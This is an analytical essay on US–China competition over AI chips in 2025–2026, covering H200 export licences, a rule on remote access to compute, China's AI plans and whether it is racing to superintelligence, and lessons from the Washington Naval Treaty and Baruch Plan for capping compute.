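Suppose the United States has 75 units of AI computing power and China has 15, roughly their shares in the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled. American companies then buy 20 units' worth of H200s, and Chinese companies buy the 10 that the cap allows. The totals become 95 and 25, so the gap grows from 60 to 70, and the United States is better off by Grieco's formula, which counts the gap. But its advantage falls from 5 to 1 to 3.8 to 1. If a contest between AI systems depends on this ratio, the sale has helped China. To keep the original ratio, American companies would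 have to add 50 units in the same period, most of them newer chips that China cannot buy.

The promises about supply protect American chip buyers as well as American security. They gave those buyers part of what they had lost when Congress dropped the provision from the defence bill. The January terms fit both explanations, because a government worried about its lead and the American companies themselves would both want those companies served first.

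### Which buyers received licences

On 19 November 2026, Mast's committee used its powers under the export control law to publish the licensing records. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) puts the exact total at 879,868, across 21 applications approved by 11 May.

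The table adds details from Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* about four buyers that the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list when approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes, since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | No, formally listed in June 2026 |
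| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No, formally listed in June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No, formally listed in June 2026 |
| All applications | About 3.4 million | 879,868 | |

The department approved about 26 per cent of what companies requested, so its review was more than a formality. Officials seem to have focused more on limiting how much computing power any one company could buy than on the company's identity or military ties. Tencent received everything it requested despite being on the Pentagon's list of companies with military ties, while Alibaba, which was not formally on the list, received 8 per cent. Alibaba had requested more than the department approved for all companies combined.

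Chris McGuire, a former US official quoted in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026), found it astonishing that more than 30 per cent of the chips were for companies the Pentagon ties to China's military. His criticism is strongest for Tencent, since the other three joined the list after their approvals. (The Pentagon had briefly added them in February and then withdrawn the listing, which suggests that the administration had not settled its view of them.)

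A structural realist could defend a limit on volume, because chips sold to civilian buyers can also do military work. But the approved total was still large, and a state trying to keep the largest possible lead would not have approved it. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have as much processing power as about 5.9 million H20s, and there would be six times as many of them as the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

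By May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Reuters reporting cited by Outlook India. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

### Why Beijing turned most of the chips away

By then the main obstacle was Beijing's restriction on H200 imports. About 600,000 of the chips were stored in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. The stored chips were three times the total number of AI chips Kessler had thought Huawei could make in 2025, and the H200 is better than Huawei's chips.

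Beijing's refusal fits Waltz's point about dependence on a rival's goods, since the United States had already withheld the H20 once. Both governments seem to have expected the sales to reduce demand for Chinese chips, which is why Trump wanted them and Beijing restricted them. Concern about relative gains led the buyer to restrict this trade, even though it needed the chips more than the seller did.

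Chinese technology companies badly wanted H200 chips, and Alibaba sought nearly a million. The Chinese government mostly overrode these companies, whereas Nvidia had persuaded the US government to change course. Relations between state and society, one of the four factors that Ripsman, Taliaferro and Lobell name, could account for the difference. Beijing partly relented and allowed some sales from the summer of 2026, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. That figure covers all licensed chips of the H200's generation. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, it would represent about 80,000 chips, a small fraction of the number Washington had approved.

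Other motives could explain the same behaviour. A government that wants to develop a new industry often restricts imports from friends as well as rivals, to give its own producers customers. Beijing may also have been holding out for Blackwell chips, as Fearon's account of bargaining would suggest. Neither motive fits well with the idea that China's leaders expected the race for superintelligence to end within a year or two. That expectation would have given them good reason to buy the chips at once and worry about Huawei later.

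### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could get around both governments by renting computing power. Under guidance that Greenberg Traurig (2026) describes, American exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But a Chinese company could still train a model on chips it rented from, for example, a Malaysian owner. The Commerce Department had long advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export.

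On 16 November 2026 the department released a rule to close this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to a data centre that later starts serving such customers with chips it already owns. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H200s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on nearly three times that many comparable chips.

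The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of diversion. It formally cancels the Biden administration's diffusion rule, but all five countries were in that rule's middle tier. The Trump administration thus returned within eighteen months to part of a policy it had rejected, as one would expect if rivalry with China limits how far any president can depart from controls.

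The structural explanation cannot account for the rule's date. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Officials also suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, and Huang has said that he gave her no sensitive information. The rule appeared four days after he resigned. The scandal can explain why it appeared that week, but the plan to restrict rented chips must be older, because officials could not have written such a complicated rule in four days and National Law Review calls it long-awaited.

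Officials had disagreed about that plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this unusual wording as a sign of a split between agencies. The bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Companies may therefore challenge the rule in court.

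The bureau was also under pressure that month. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia's top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang* mentions reports that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted Commerce Department investigators about a smuggling inquiry into Megaspeed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that observers expected intense scrutiny from Congress, where Democrats were about to take control. Any of this could have helped the agencies that wanted a stricter rule prevail. If so, policy moved closer to what structural realists expect because a domestic scandal had weakened the main lobbyist against the stricter rule.

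Exceptions in the rule favour American business. Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new requirement for the five countries if the exporter reports them, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt from the limit on remote access. American cloud companies presumably lobbied for the first exception, though the US government can also supervise their data centres more easily.

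On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not explain why, and Washington had not withdrawn the licences. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said that China had largely refused delivery even before the halt, which would have given Nvidia little reason to keep shipping. Nvidia's board was also nervous about Congress and set up a committee on national security and export controls on the day of Kress's statement.

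The new rule may cost Nvidia much more than the loss of H200 sales, which were about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce that revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the rule is another restriction that costs the United States little.

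Chinese companies had more to lose from the rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. China's Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures. Beijing defended access to American chips abroad after blocking them at its own border, possibly because renting let Chinese companies train models on the best chips while Huawei kept much of the market at home.

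Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to take Huang back, and it reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, although the chairman had said on 17 November that it did not intend to. Huang has denied that Trump pressured the board. Trump told CNBC that its members had been easy to convince once the share price began to fall. A theory that treats the United States as a single actor cannot explain why, within two weeks, the same administration issued a rule that Nvidia had reason to dislike and helped restore the man who had argued most loudly for selling to China.

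### The race as a lobbying argument

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, who wanted to stop advanced chips from reaching China, told him, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang agreed that America had to win, but his first principle for winning was that the world should build its AI on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). His second was that the United States should get the best chips first and more of them than any other country, which would still allow Nvidia to sell older ones to China.

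Other companies have used the same race to argue for different policies, each of which suited the company proposing it. In proposals sent to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI argued that American developers might lose to China if they could not train on copyrighted material, and Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, including on the H20. OpenAI had copyright lawsuits to defend, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. Anthropic later gave up some revenue by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies, which makes its stated concern about security somewhat more credible.

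Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American talk of a race to superintelligence went beyond the evidence about China and could help cause such a race. His argument raises a difficulty for neoclassical realists, who hold that the distribution of power creates pressures that leaders then perceive well or badly. But few officials can judge for themselves how close China is or what a given chip would add, and they get much of their information from companies with products to sell. When an official says that rivalry with China requires a policy, an analyst cannot count the claim as evidence of structural pressure without checking who supplied the estimates behind it.

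The H200 decision shows how much can depend on such an estimate. Trump accepted Huang's claim that selling chips to China would keep it from developing its own. Moolenaar, a fellow Republican focused on the same rival, thought Huawei was about to fall back even if the US sold China no chips. The committee's records show how many chips each company could buy, but not whether anyone in the administration tested Huang's claim before approving the sales.

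## China's AI strategy and what it shows about its aims

Beijing turned away most of the H200 chips it could have bought, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is racing for superintelligence. Offensive realists expect a rising power to try to overtake the leader when it can, but their theory doesn't predict which technology that power will prioritize. China's plans and spending are the best public evidence of whether it aims to reach superintelligence before the United States or to gain power in some other way.

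### What the plans put first

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to this plan. Offensive realists would expect such an ambition from a rising power, but states with no hope of hegemony have similar ambitions. In 2021, for example, the British government promised to make Britain a "global AI superpower".

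Eight years later, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as AI Plus, set targets for using AI. It covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Because these targets count devices as well as agents, China could largely meet them by selling phones and cars that run modest models.

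AI Plus also covers frontier research. The State Council calls for new model architectures, better AI chips, very large computing clusters and long-term state investment. But as Transformer notes, the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. Those purposes also matter for China's power, since a shrinking workforce is one reason Mearsheimer expects China to stay behind the United States.

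The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2026, gives AI a much larger place than its predecessor did. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments. An English translation, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, shows three priorities:

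- Spread through the economy: planners want to extend AI Plus and "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications".
- Self-reliance: they promise "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software, where China still depends on foreign suppliers.
- Frontier capability: they call for work on model architectures and more efficient training, and for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters".

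The plan describes world politics largely in realist terms. It refers to a profound shift in the balance of power, growing threats from "hegemony and power politics", and a need to win the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". Chorzempa sees striking similarities with the American AI Action Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and spread. According to Janes, a publisher of defence intelligence, the military part of the plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and unmanned systems.

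The plan contains very little about general AI. Planners encourage "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" in a sentence that also covers AI agents and robots. A separate item on brain science lists building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" alongside work on treating brain diseases. The chapters on AI do not mention superintelligence.

Sources disagree on what "general" means in the AI goals of China's 15th Five-Year Plan. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says that the Chinese term has appeared in official AI plans since 2017 and may be closer to "general-purpose AI", meaning AI with many uses. Xinhua,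 the state news agency, used the stronger translation, "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Under either translation, exploring paths is a weak commitment compared with the plan's promise of decisive breakthroughs in chips.

### Money and computing power

China spends far less than the United States on frontier AI by most measures, but each measure misses something.

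| Measure | United States | China | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2024 | $109 billion | $9 billion | State funds, and research that companies pay for from their own profits |
| Public money | The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for 2024 | Government venture funds invested about $184 billion in AI companies from 2000 to 2023 | Secret programmes, tax breaks, and cheap land and electricity. The figures also cover different periods and purposes |
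| Capital spending by large technology companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $400 billion in 2025 | Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years from 2025 | Other Chinese companies, lower building costs in China, and how much of the American total went on things other than AI |
| Share of computing power in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues | About 75 per cent | About 15 per cent | Systems that owners hide, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and how fully anyone uses them |

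The figures for private investment come from Stanford's AI Index for 2025, and the estimate for Chinese government funds comes from the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues. Investment figures are an especially poor measure of Chinese developers. DeepSeek barely appears in them because it grew out of a hedge fund whose profits paid for its early work. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI, but Zhipu is much smaller than ByteDance or Alibaba, which can pay for AI out of their other businesses.

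Chinese state funding narrows the gap with American AI investment but does not close it. Even if Chinese government funds had put $25 billion into AI companies in 2024, about three times their yearly average since 2000, China's total investment would have been $34 billion, less than a third of American private investment alone.

China could afford to spend much more on AI. The five-year plan puts the country's annual output above 140 trillion yuan and research spending at 2.8 per cent of that, or about 3.9 trillion yuan a year. A tenth of one year's research spending would pay for Alibaba's whole three-year programme. If Beijing believed that superintelligence would decide which country dominated the world, it could find the money for a crash programme, although money alone would not get it the best chips.

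China also makes poor use of some of its chips. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that many state-owned companies and government agencies run their own small data centres. A state-backed think tank puts China's use of cloud services at about 28 per cent, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Small centres compete for the same scarce chips and allocate them less efficiently than large cloud companies do. Planners therefore want a national network that sends work to underused centres. Schaefer regards this plan as a response to American export controls.

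### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case that China is not racing to superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But they are more guarded about China's aims, writing that it does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public".

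An article in Transformer reports that China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that spread through whole economies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The article also says that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch for government funding.

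These sources are less independent than they look. The *Transformer* article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on the same group's work. But analysts outside that group read the five-year plan in much the same way. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing prioritizes broad deployment rather than focusing only on the frontier.

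The claim is also stronger for the Chinese state than for Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. American companies were also pursuing AGI before Washington took much interest, so Beijing's current lack of interest may not last.

According to a second reading, China would race if it could. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, thinks that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese companies because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Wide use of AI suits China's strengths, such as a large industrial base and plenty of data from particular industries. Ng offers this as a reason to stop describing the competition as a race, but it supports the second reading just as well,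 because a shortage of chips and capital could lead China to favor wide use even if it would rather race.

The shortage of chips explains much, including the planners' interest in efficient training and DeepSeek's complaints about export controls. It doesn't by itself explain why Beijing turned away Nvidia's H200 chips, but a plan to protect China's own chip industry for a long competition could. Beijing would then still be competing for power, but on a timetable that rules out a rush to superintelligence.

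In *The Great AI Game*, a paper for an Austrian research institute, Späth (2026) doubts that China can treat AI like electricity. He argues that most countries can manage without their own frontier models, but that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because frontier models, compute and talent will help determine which of them becomes the global hegemon. But he also finds that open-source models consistently catch up with the frontier within months. As long as they do, finishing first is worth less than he suggests, and a state that cares only about power could sensibly let its rival pay for the discoveries and then copy them.

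The third reading is that China conceals its aims, as it has done before. Mao called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but in 1955 his government secretly decided to build one. American satellites found the test site, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly predicted a test about two weeks before it took place in October 1964. Outsiders knew about the project but misjudged how far it had got. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, and China exploded a uranium one.

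A secret Chinese project to build superintelligence would probably leave traces, since it would need many scarce chips, a lot of electricity and some of the country's best researchers. Nobody has published convincing evidence of such a project. But people who already believe China is hiding one can take the lack of evidence as a sign that the secrecy is working, so they need to say in advance what would change their minds.

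None of these readings shows that China has modest aims. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies more than by dominating a few new industries. A government that shared Ding's view and wanted as much power as possible would adopt something like AI Plus, but so might one that wanted only security. China's strategy is therefore better evidence of what Beijing believes about AI than of how much power it wants. If Beijing expected the first superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, offensive realism would predict a crash programme, and the lack of one would count against the theory. Without that expectation, wide adoption is consistent with both offensive and defensive realism.

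Experts disagree even about what Beijing believes. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, argues that Beijing regards AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, so the comparison with electricity seems to understate how significant Beijing thinks AI is. She also describes much of China's enthusiasm for AI as hype.

### What would settle the question

The best test of China's aims will come when it has enough advanced chips of its own. If it is not racing, most of the new chips should go to running finished models for factories, hospitals and offices. If only the chip shortage has held it back, a growing share should go to a few huge clusters for training frontier models, and the feasibility studies in the five-year plan should lead quickly to construction. If it is concealing a project, known data centres should hold noticeably fewer chips than China makes and imports, and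 leading researchers might stop publishing.

The planned national computing network would spread work across many data centres, whereas frontier training usually needs a very large number of chips with fast links between them. The network alone is therefore not evidence of a race, and *Transformer* is right that Beijing has not gathered the country's compute for a single AGI effort. A government-backed cluster reserved for one or two developers would weaken that argument.

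Companies' behaviour can make the test harder to interpret, because they can use the same chips to train models and to run them. A Chinese developer that stopped releasing its weights might be obeying Beijing or might want to charge more. Chorzempa notes that the five-year plan leaves companies such as Alibaba free to keep their models closed. American policy could also make the test less informative. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might feel compelled to race if the belief in a race takes hold, so a Chinese crash programme that followed an American one would be weak evidence of what China had wanted before.

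### Chinese scholars on rivalry and racing

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, China's best-known realist, does not expect the rivalry to fade. His theory, moral realism, accepts that power matters most in world politics but holds that the quality of a country's leadership shapes how it uses its power. Two states in the same position can therefore behave differently, which puts him closer to neoclassical realism than to Mearsheimer. *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age* (2020) argues that the United States and China would compete mainly over digital technology. Yan had written a year earlier that nuclear weapons would keep this competition from turning into a direct war, producing an "uneasy peace".

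In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, rejects the image of a race altogether, for three reasons. AI depends on supply chains, researchers and open-source work that cross borders, so it is not a zero-sum contest. A race rewards speed and makes it harder to share information about risks. It also deepens mistrust, because officials start to see even a rival's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao wants the two countries to manage shared risks separately from their competition over capabilities, which she expects to continue.

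Her third reason is the security dilemma, though she doesn't use the term, and she connects it to a danger particular to AI. If an AI system fails without warning, the other side may be unable to tell the failure from an attack, and it may have very little time to decide. Two states in a declared race would be more inclined to assume it was an attack.

An offensive realist would reply that a country behind in a race has an interest in persuading the leader to stop. That is a reason to check Xiao's claims, but it does not make them wrong, and American writers with no such interest make similar ones. Her first reason is the weakest, because export controls have shown that a state can deny its rival goods produced by a global supply chain. Dependence on other countries can therefore give states as much reason to fear each other as to cooperate.

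Other Chinese scientists question the American view of what counts as AGI. According to Transformer, both Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, believe that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Zhu is sceptical that larger language models will lead to AGI. If the Chinese government listens to them, its heavy support for robots may be part of its search for AGI rather than an alternative to it.

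American statements also affect this debate. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. She recalls a Chinese participant at a meeting there saying that the plan's language about a race for global dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that talk of a race could help cause one.

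### Why present intentions offer little reassurance

Even if American officials learned that China's leaders had no wish to race, Mearsheimer would still advise them to prepare for a race, because leaders can be replaced or change their minds. If there were a 3 per cent chance each year that an expansionist government would replace a peaceful one, the chance of still facing a peaceful government after 20 years would be only about 54 per cent. The realist Sebastian Rosato goes further, arguing in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014–15) that states cannot be confident even of one another's current intentions, because only a few leaders know them and those leaders have reasons to lie.

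If AI timelines are short, the government's present intentions would be a fairly good guide to the period of the race, because over three years the same 3 per cent annual risk leaves a 91 per cent chance that it will still be peaceful. But a state that gained a decisive strategic advantage would keep it under later leaders, whose intentions nobody can vouch for.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) develops the defensive reply, which Glaser also made, that a state can reassure its rival by accepting limits a greedy state would refuse. Suppose an arms limit would do 2 units of harm to a state that wants only security, but 8 to an expansionist state, because it had plans for the weapons. If calming the rival brings either state a benefit of 5, only the peaceful state will accept the limit. If the benefit is 10, the signal fails because the expansionist will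 accept too. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose 1988 announcement that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops helped persuade Western governments that Soviet aims had changed. Rosato objects that states can rarely risk such signals, since a cut large enough to be convincing may leave them exposed.

By this standard, the absence of superintelligence from China's plans is a weak signal, because it is easy to leave a word out of a document. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent estimate that China is secretly racing. If a racing China would publish such plans 80 per cent of the time and a non-racing China 90 per cent of the time, reading them should lower that estimate only to 47 per cent. Turning away powerful chips is more informative because it means giving up computing power. If a racing China would do so 20 per cent of the time and a non-racing China 60 per cent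 of the time, that alone would lower the estimate from 50 to 25 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, and an analyst who thought Beijing was protecting Huawei for a longer race would choose figures closer together for the chip decision.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that a state could signal cooperative aims by sharing its AI safety research, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would be useful in any case, but it would reveal little about the state's aims. No state wants its rival to lose control of an AI, so even an expansionist government would have reason to share. Releasing open-weight models is similarly ambiguous, because it helps a trailing country win users and the country has no lead to give up.

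China could send a clearer signal by letting foreign inspectors count the chips in its largest clusters, or by promising to keep those clusters below a certain size. While China is short of chips, it would give up little by limiting cluster size, and Washington could dismiss the offer as a way to slow the leader. The promise would be much more convincing if China were able to build clusters above the limit.

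## Three arms control negotiations and how they handled relative gains

If China offered to limit the size of its AI clusters, Washington would ask what it had to give up in return and how it could check that China was complying. Great powers negotiated over the same questions about battleships in 1921–22, atomic bombs in 1946 and nuclear missiles in 1969–72. The talks on battleships and missiles produced treaties that allowed unequal numbers, while the talks on atomic bombs failed.

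A cap on compute could restrict all the computing power in a country, or only the amount that developers use to train a single model. A total cap would be easier to check but would cost the civilian economy far more.

### Battleships and an unequal ratio

The United States, Britain and Japan all planned larger battle fleets after the First World War. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap many of those they had, and keep their fleets in a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty limited the total tonnage of replacement capital ships to 525,000 each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). No new capital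 ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches.

Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 per cent of American strength. They assumed that an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender to win. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's under a 70 per cent ratio and 1.67 times as large under a 60 per cent ratio.

Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō accepted 60 per cent after the Americans and British agreed to freeze fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. The United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, so its fleet would have to fight far from a major base. If the fleet lost a tenth of its strength on the voyage, its advantage over Japan's would fall from 1.67 to 1.5. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance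 in the western Pacific. A critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) complained that all the talk about the ratio was "merely a cloud of dust" that hid this gain.

Japan could also accept the ratio because it matched the fleets the treaty left in place. Japan kept 301,320 tons, about 60 per cent of the 500,650 that the United States initially kept, and the alternative was a race against a much richer country. Hughes gave up little in return, since he expected Congress to refuse to pay for Pacific bases anyway. He also knew roughly what terms Japan would accept, which makes it easier to avoid the long bargaining that Fearon describes. American code-breakers had read Japanese cables that confirmed press reports of those terms, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the naval treaties.

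Offensive realists have more trouble explaining why the United States settled for naval parity with Britain when it could probably have outbuilt everyone. President Harding was ready to threaten an arms race if the other powers refused to limit their fleets. But Congress was reluctant to pay for one, and Senator William Borah was trying to cut naval spending. Congress might therefore never have funded the lead that the United States gave up.

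The limits on capital ships held for over a decade, but navies competed in the types the treaty left unrestricted, especially cruisers. The 1930 London conference gave Japan nearly 70 per cent of American strength in smaller warships overall, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. The compromise enraged many Japanese officers. A gunman shot the prime minister who had backed it, and opponents of the treaties drove its supporters out of influential posts in the navy. Japan then demanded the same upper limit as Britain and the United States, and left the next London conference in January 1936 when they refused.

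An equal limit would have made Japan the strongest power in its own waters, because Britain and the United States had other oceans to guard. Their refusal to accept one fits both schools of realism. Japan's decision to leave the treaty is more puzzling, since it freed the United States, a richer rival, to build ships and fortify islands. In 1940 Congress approved a 70 per cent expansion of the US Navy. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, governments by the mid-1930s treated fleets as measures of status and saw military spending as a cure for the Depression. Japan's finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, opposed the build-up until rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936. Neoclassical realism therefore explains the end of the treaty better than the balance of power does.

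Negotiators could count chips much as the Washington negotiators counted ships, but they would need a common unit. The Washington treaty measured every ship without its fuel, so all five powers used the same standard. Chips vary in processing power, so a compute cap would have to limit total processing power instead of the number of chips. Better training methods would also weaken the cap. If they halved the compute needed for a given model every year, after three years a developer could use the permitted amount to train a model that would have needed eight times as much when the cap was set. The Washington powers scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight years, which would be far too late for AI.

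The ratio would be harder to agree on. A cap that preserved the five-to-one American advantage in Pilz and colleagues' dataset would leave China with 20 per cent of the American total, and Japan had thought 60 per cent humiliating. One possible compromise would follow the treaty, which set the same limits on ship and gun size for every navy but allowed unequal total tonnage. The two governments could set the same maximum for any single training run and let the United States keep more compute overall. China could then train models as large as America's but run fewer copies. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would still refuse this compromise.

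### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for controlling atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage all the dangerous activities, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

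The Soviet Union would thus have had to abandon its own project and let foreigners survey its uranium while the Americans still had their bombs. If Washington then backed out, it would keep its monopoly and know much more about Soviet industry, and the Soviet project would have lost years. Suppose a world without atomic bombs was worth 10 units to Moscow, building its own bomb was worth 6, and accepting the plan and then seeing the Americans back out was worth nothing. Moscow would accept only if it thought the Americans were at least 60 per cent likely to give up their bombs.

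The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. The United States would have had to give up its advantage before it could check whether a secret Soviet project was continuing. Each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first, and the talks failed.

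The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American study on which Baruch based his plan, had partly anticipated this difficulty. It proposed that the international authority spread its plants among countries, so that no great power would be left without any if the agreement collapsed. But the United States would still have led in knowledge, because even if both sides had kept every promise, its scientists would have known how to build a working bomb and Soviet scientists would never have tested one.

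Historians disagree about how much the order of steps mattered. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Among them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, while Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, American domestic politics, worries about sovereignty and the growing hostility of the Cold War. The order of steps gave Stalin sufficient reason to refuse, but he had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and might have refused any plan that stopped it.

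Washington would repeat Baruch's mistake if it asked to inspect Chinese data centres now and promised to slow its own companies later. Compute is easier to give up in small steps than a monopoly on the bomb. Each side could switch off, say, 5 per cent of its largest clusters every month, and if one side stopped doing so, the other could stop too, having lost little. But inspectors could not be as sure that a state had given up a finished model, because its developer could delete the weights in front of them and keep a copy elsewhere. If one state already had a model that seemed likely to give it a decisive strategic advantage, a cap on compute would leave it with that model and stop its rival from training one. The cap would therefore have to come before such a model existed.

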